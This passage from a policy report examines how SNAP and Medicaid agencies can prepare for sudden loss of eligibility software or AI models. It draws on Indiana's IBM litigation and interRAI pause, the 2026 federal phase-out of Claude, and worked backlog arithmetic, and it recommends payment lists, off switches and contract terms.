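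Indiana and IBM sued each other in 2010, and a central question was whether IBM's breach was "material", according to Indiana Office of Court Services' *State v. International Business Machines Corp* (2016). The litigation lasted until 2019, when Indiana's Supreme Court left IBM owing more than $70 million, which was $128 million in damages less nearly $50 million that the state owed IBM, according to Insurance Journal's *Indiana Court* (2019). Most of the damages depended on treating the more expensive hybrid as essentially the same service that IBM had promised, a partly dissenting judge noted in a ruling summarised by the Indiana Office of Court Services. A contract that defined an acceptable replacement, and who pays for it, might have avoided some of that argument. The court record is mostly about money and is a poor guide to how many families missed payments during the handover.

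The same state agency stopped another system in 2026. In January its case managers began using an assessment tool and algorithm called interRAI to judge whether disabled people need enough care to qualify for Medicaid services at home. The agency had been approving nearly everyone and thought the approval rate should be closer to 90%. Denials surged, and on 31 August the agency paused decisions on assessments awaiting its review.

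An official announced the pause at a committee meeting three weeks later and gave no end date, according to Indiana Public Media's *Medicaid waiver denials paused amid rush to process* (2026). Decisions resumed in early October, with specially trained assessors joining the case managers. Indiana Capital Chronicle's *Indiana reviews Medicaid waiver assessments amid scrutiny of new tool* (2026) reports that the agency blamed inconsistent assessments by case managers and remained "fully confident" in the tool. Better-trained assessors should help with inconsistency, but they can't correct a badly chosen threshold. The Arc of Indiana, a disability rights group, is still asking how the agency turns the answers into a decision.

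The agency ordered new assessments for people with pending denials and withdrew denials that were under appeal or that people had complained about. Someone who received a denial in March and did not appeal or complain may therefore have been left out. CMS handled this better in 2023 by requiring states to identify the affected people.

### Losing a supplier or a model

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, in a dispute over the company's limits on military uses of its model Claude. Agencies had six months to phase them out, according to Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). Civilian agencies acted on this order rather than on the Pentagon's separate designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

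Some agencies stopped using Claude in less than six months. At HHS, thousands of employees had a few hours to save their chats and coding projects, The Hill reported. The department told its divisions only afterwards to work out which of their systems depended on Claude and what could replace it, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. An agency should identify these dependencies and possible replacements before it has to stop using a system.

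The switch was easy where staff already had alternatives. About 100 engineers at the Treasury moved to other coding tools without much trouble. The State Department had built its internal chatbot to run on several models, but the replacement, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had information only up to May 2024, according to TechRadar. In a benefits office, such a model would lack the July 2025 SNAP changes unless the software supplied the current manual. NASA had two chatbots with no obvious substitute. An employee of the Food and Drug Administration, which had spent a year training reviewers on Claude, told NOTUS that nothing else was as good for serious scientific work.

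Four weeks after the order, a judge suspended it, and GSA (2026), the agency that buys technology for the government, restored Claude. In August the same judge ruled that the government-wide ban was unlawful, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in September, but that ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The administration also restricted two newer Claude models in June and lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. Access can evidently end and return abruptly, so an agency that switches models should keep the old prompts, test results and settings.

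None of the federal uses FedScoop described involved benefit eligibility, but state tools could lose their models in much the same way. Code for America's policy navigator depends on Claude, and the Michigan and Nevada tools depend on Google.

Vendors also retire models on a schedule. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a public model is retired, but says that other dates may apply on cloud platforms. DigitalOcean, one such platform, emails customers 14 days before a retirement. Requests to a retired model return an error. Automated workflows that still used Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 were due to fail on the models' retirement date in June 2026, according to Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*. Sixty days is enough to run a private test set on a replacement and adjust the prompt. If the change also needs federal approval, 60 days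 may be too short, and 14 days almost certainly is.

Replacing the supplier of a whole eligibility system takes far longer. At least 25 states have awarded Deloitte contracts to build or run such systems, according to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*. If Deloitte had to withdraw suddenly, those states would compete for the same few replacements.

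### Who keeps getting paid

The most important choice in a fallback procedure is what happens to people when nobody can decide their case. People already on Medicaid mostly stay covered if they return their renewal paperwork.

SNAP benefits end when the approval period ends. States can lengthen short approval periods, but only up to a federal maximum. If a system were stopped for a long time, the state would probably need help from USDA.

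Suppose 10,000 households come up for renewal while the system is stopped, each receives $300 a month, and 10% no longer qualify. Paying all of them for another month sends $300,000 to ineligible households, while paying none of them withholds $2.7 million from eligible ones. The first mistake also does less harm to households, especially if the agency waives repayment where the law allows.

Continuing payments has a cost. GAO auditors found that a software defect in California kept about 175,000 people on Medicaid who should have left the program. Overpayments also raise a state's SNAP error rate, so states should agree with USDA in advance on how reviewers will treat payments made during a stop.

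New applicants have no earlier decision to rely on. Federal regulations give states 30 days to decide a SNAP application and get benefits to an eligible household, or seven days if the household is in urgent need. Medicaid agencies have 45 days, or 90 if the person applies because of a disability. In urgent SNAP cases, a state can already confirm the applicant's identity and postpone other proof, and hospitals can grant temporary Medicaid coverage after asking a few questions. An agency could prepare a similar provisional approval for other applicants, though it might need a waiver, and some families would later owe money.

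### A stop in numbers

In this invented example, an agency receives 2,000 applications a day. Without its software, staff can decide 900, so the backlog grows by 1,100 a day and reaches 11,000 after ten working days. Once the software is back, staff working overtime can decide 2,600 a day. Since 2,000 new applications still arrive daily, the backlog shrinks by only 600 a day and takes about 18 working days to clear.

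The next table extends the example to longer stops. The last column gives the delay that each stop adds to normal processing, assuming that staff take the oldest applications first.

| Length of stop | Backlog at restart | Time to clear it | Longest added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 working days | 11,000 | 18 working days | 5.5 working days (about 8 calendar days) |
| 30 working days | 33,000 | 55 working days | 16.5 working days (about 23 calendar days) |
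| 60 working days | 66,000 | 110 working days | 33 working days (about 46 calendar days) |

In a ten-day stop, the person who waits longest applies halfway through the fifth day. By then 9,000 people have applied before them, and staff need the full ten days to decide those cases. People who apply later wait less because the queue moves faster after the restart.

Stopping the software for ten days would not by itself break the 30-day SNAP limit, but it could break the seven-day limit for urgent cases. A 60-day stop would break both the SNAP limit and the usual Medicaid limit. If 400 of the 2,000 daily applications are urgent, staff can decide those on the day they arrive, but doing so raises the longest delay for other applicants in a ten-day stop from 5.5 to about seven working days.

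Capacity after the restart matters as much as capacity during the stop. If staff could process only 2,100 cases a day with the software running, they would need 110 working days to clear the ten-day backlog.

The size of the backlog also depends on how the system is designed. If a language model only reads documents and a rule engine makes the calculation, staff can type in the figures from pay stubs when the model fails and still use the rule engine. At 1,500 decisions a day, a ten-day stop would leave a backlog of 5,000, which would take about eight days to clear.

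### What to prepare

The figure of 900 a day is a guess until the agency tests it. To decide applications manually, staff need calculation sheets, current income limits and a way to issue payments that does not depend on the stopped system. Four times a year, a team could decide 100 real applications this way, and the agency could compare the time taken and the results with those of its normal process. These rehearsals could also show whether enough staff know how to issue payments by hand.

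The agency must also keep staff who know the rules. Of the six states GAO auditors interviewed about the 2023 renewals, four had trouble hiring and training enough staff, and two had to process renewals by hand. Some officials said many of the people doing renewals had never done one. Training takes too long for an agency to wait until a system is stopped before hiring.

Those staff need records they can open without the supplier. The agency should regularly export its case files, decision records and policy versions in an ordinary format and store a copy elsewhere. The most urgent file is a simple list of every household's last payment, payment method and renewal date. With that list alone, the agency can repeat last month's payments while it sorts out the rest.

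Most of these rights have to be in the contract before anything goes wrong. Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *A Technical Guide for States to Reduce Procedural Terminations* (2026) recommends an off switch that can stop terminations for one group or for everyone, and a way to reinstate people in batches. It also recommends defining defects broadly, so that vendors cannot charge for correcting their own errors, and giving state staff direct access to the wording of notices. The group opposes work requirements and its guide reports no test results, but the 2023 fault and Florida's letters support most of its recommendations. US states have to ask for the off switch because SNAP and Medicaid rules don't require one. Indiana's experience suggests that contracts should also include a handover period longer than 60 days and an agreed price for taking over subcontractors.

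Someone also has to know when to use the switch. Indiana expected to deny about 10% of people, so it could have decided beforehand to pause if denials passed, say, 20% in any month. An agency using a language model could also pause after a failed weekly test or an unannounced change to the model. Before restarting a repaired system, staff should run it on past cases, including those that went wrong, and correct the wrong decisions it has already made, much as Australia cleared old penalties before its restart. For the first few weeks, they could decide a sample of cases without the system and compare the results.

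Finally, a notice should tell claimants whether payments will continue, how to apply while the system is stopped, whether they need to reapply and whether the appeal deadline has changed. The Arc learned of Indiana's pause only when it filed a public records request on 30 September, a month after the pause began. People deciding whether to appeal a denial that month would have wanted to know that the agency had doubts.

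### Does spare capacity cancel the savings?

An agency that buys software to save money will object to also paying the people it was supposed to replace, and the objection has some force. Suppose a worker decides nine applications a day by hand and 20 with the software. Deciding 2,000 a day then takes about 222 workers without the software and 100 with it, a saving of 122 positions. If the agency keeps 150 workers instead of 100, they can decide 1,350 applications a day while the software is stopped, and the longest added delay from a 30-day stop falls from 16.5 working days to about ten. But the agency gives up 50 of the 122 positions it had hoped to save, or about 40%.

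Those 50 people would have plenty to do between stops. With the software running, 150 workers need only about two-thirds of their time for the daily applications and could spend the rest reviewing proposed denials, checking random samples and correcting errors that appeals have uncovered. Much of this work pauses when the software does, which frees them to decide cases by hand. Repeating last month's payments needs hardly any staff. Borrowing workers from other programmes can also help in a short stop, although many states were short of staff at the same time in 2023.

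The objection is strongest for an agency that adopted the software because it couldn't hire enough people, especially now that states pay more of SNAP's administrative costs. Such an agency can't keep 50 spare caseworkers, but it can still keep the payment list, the off switch and a few people who can handle urgent cases by hand. It should also be slower to automate essential steps.
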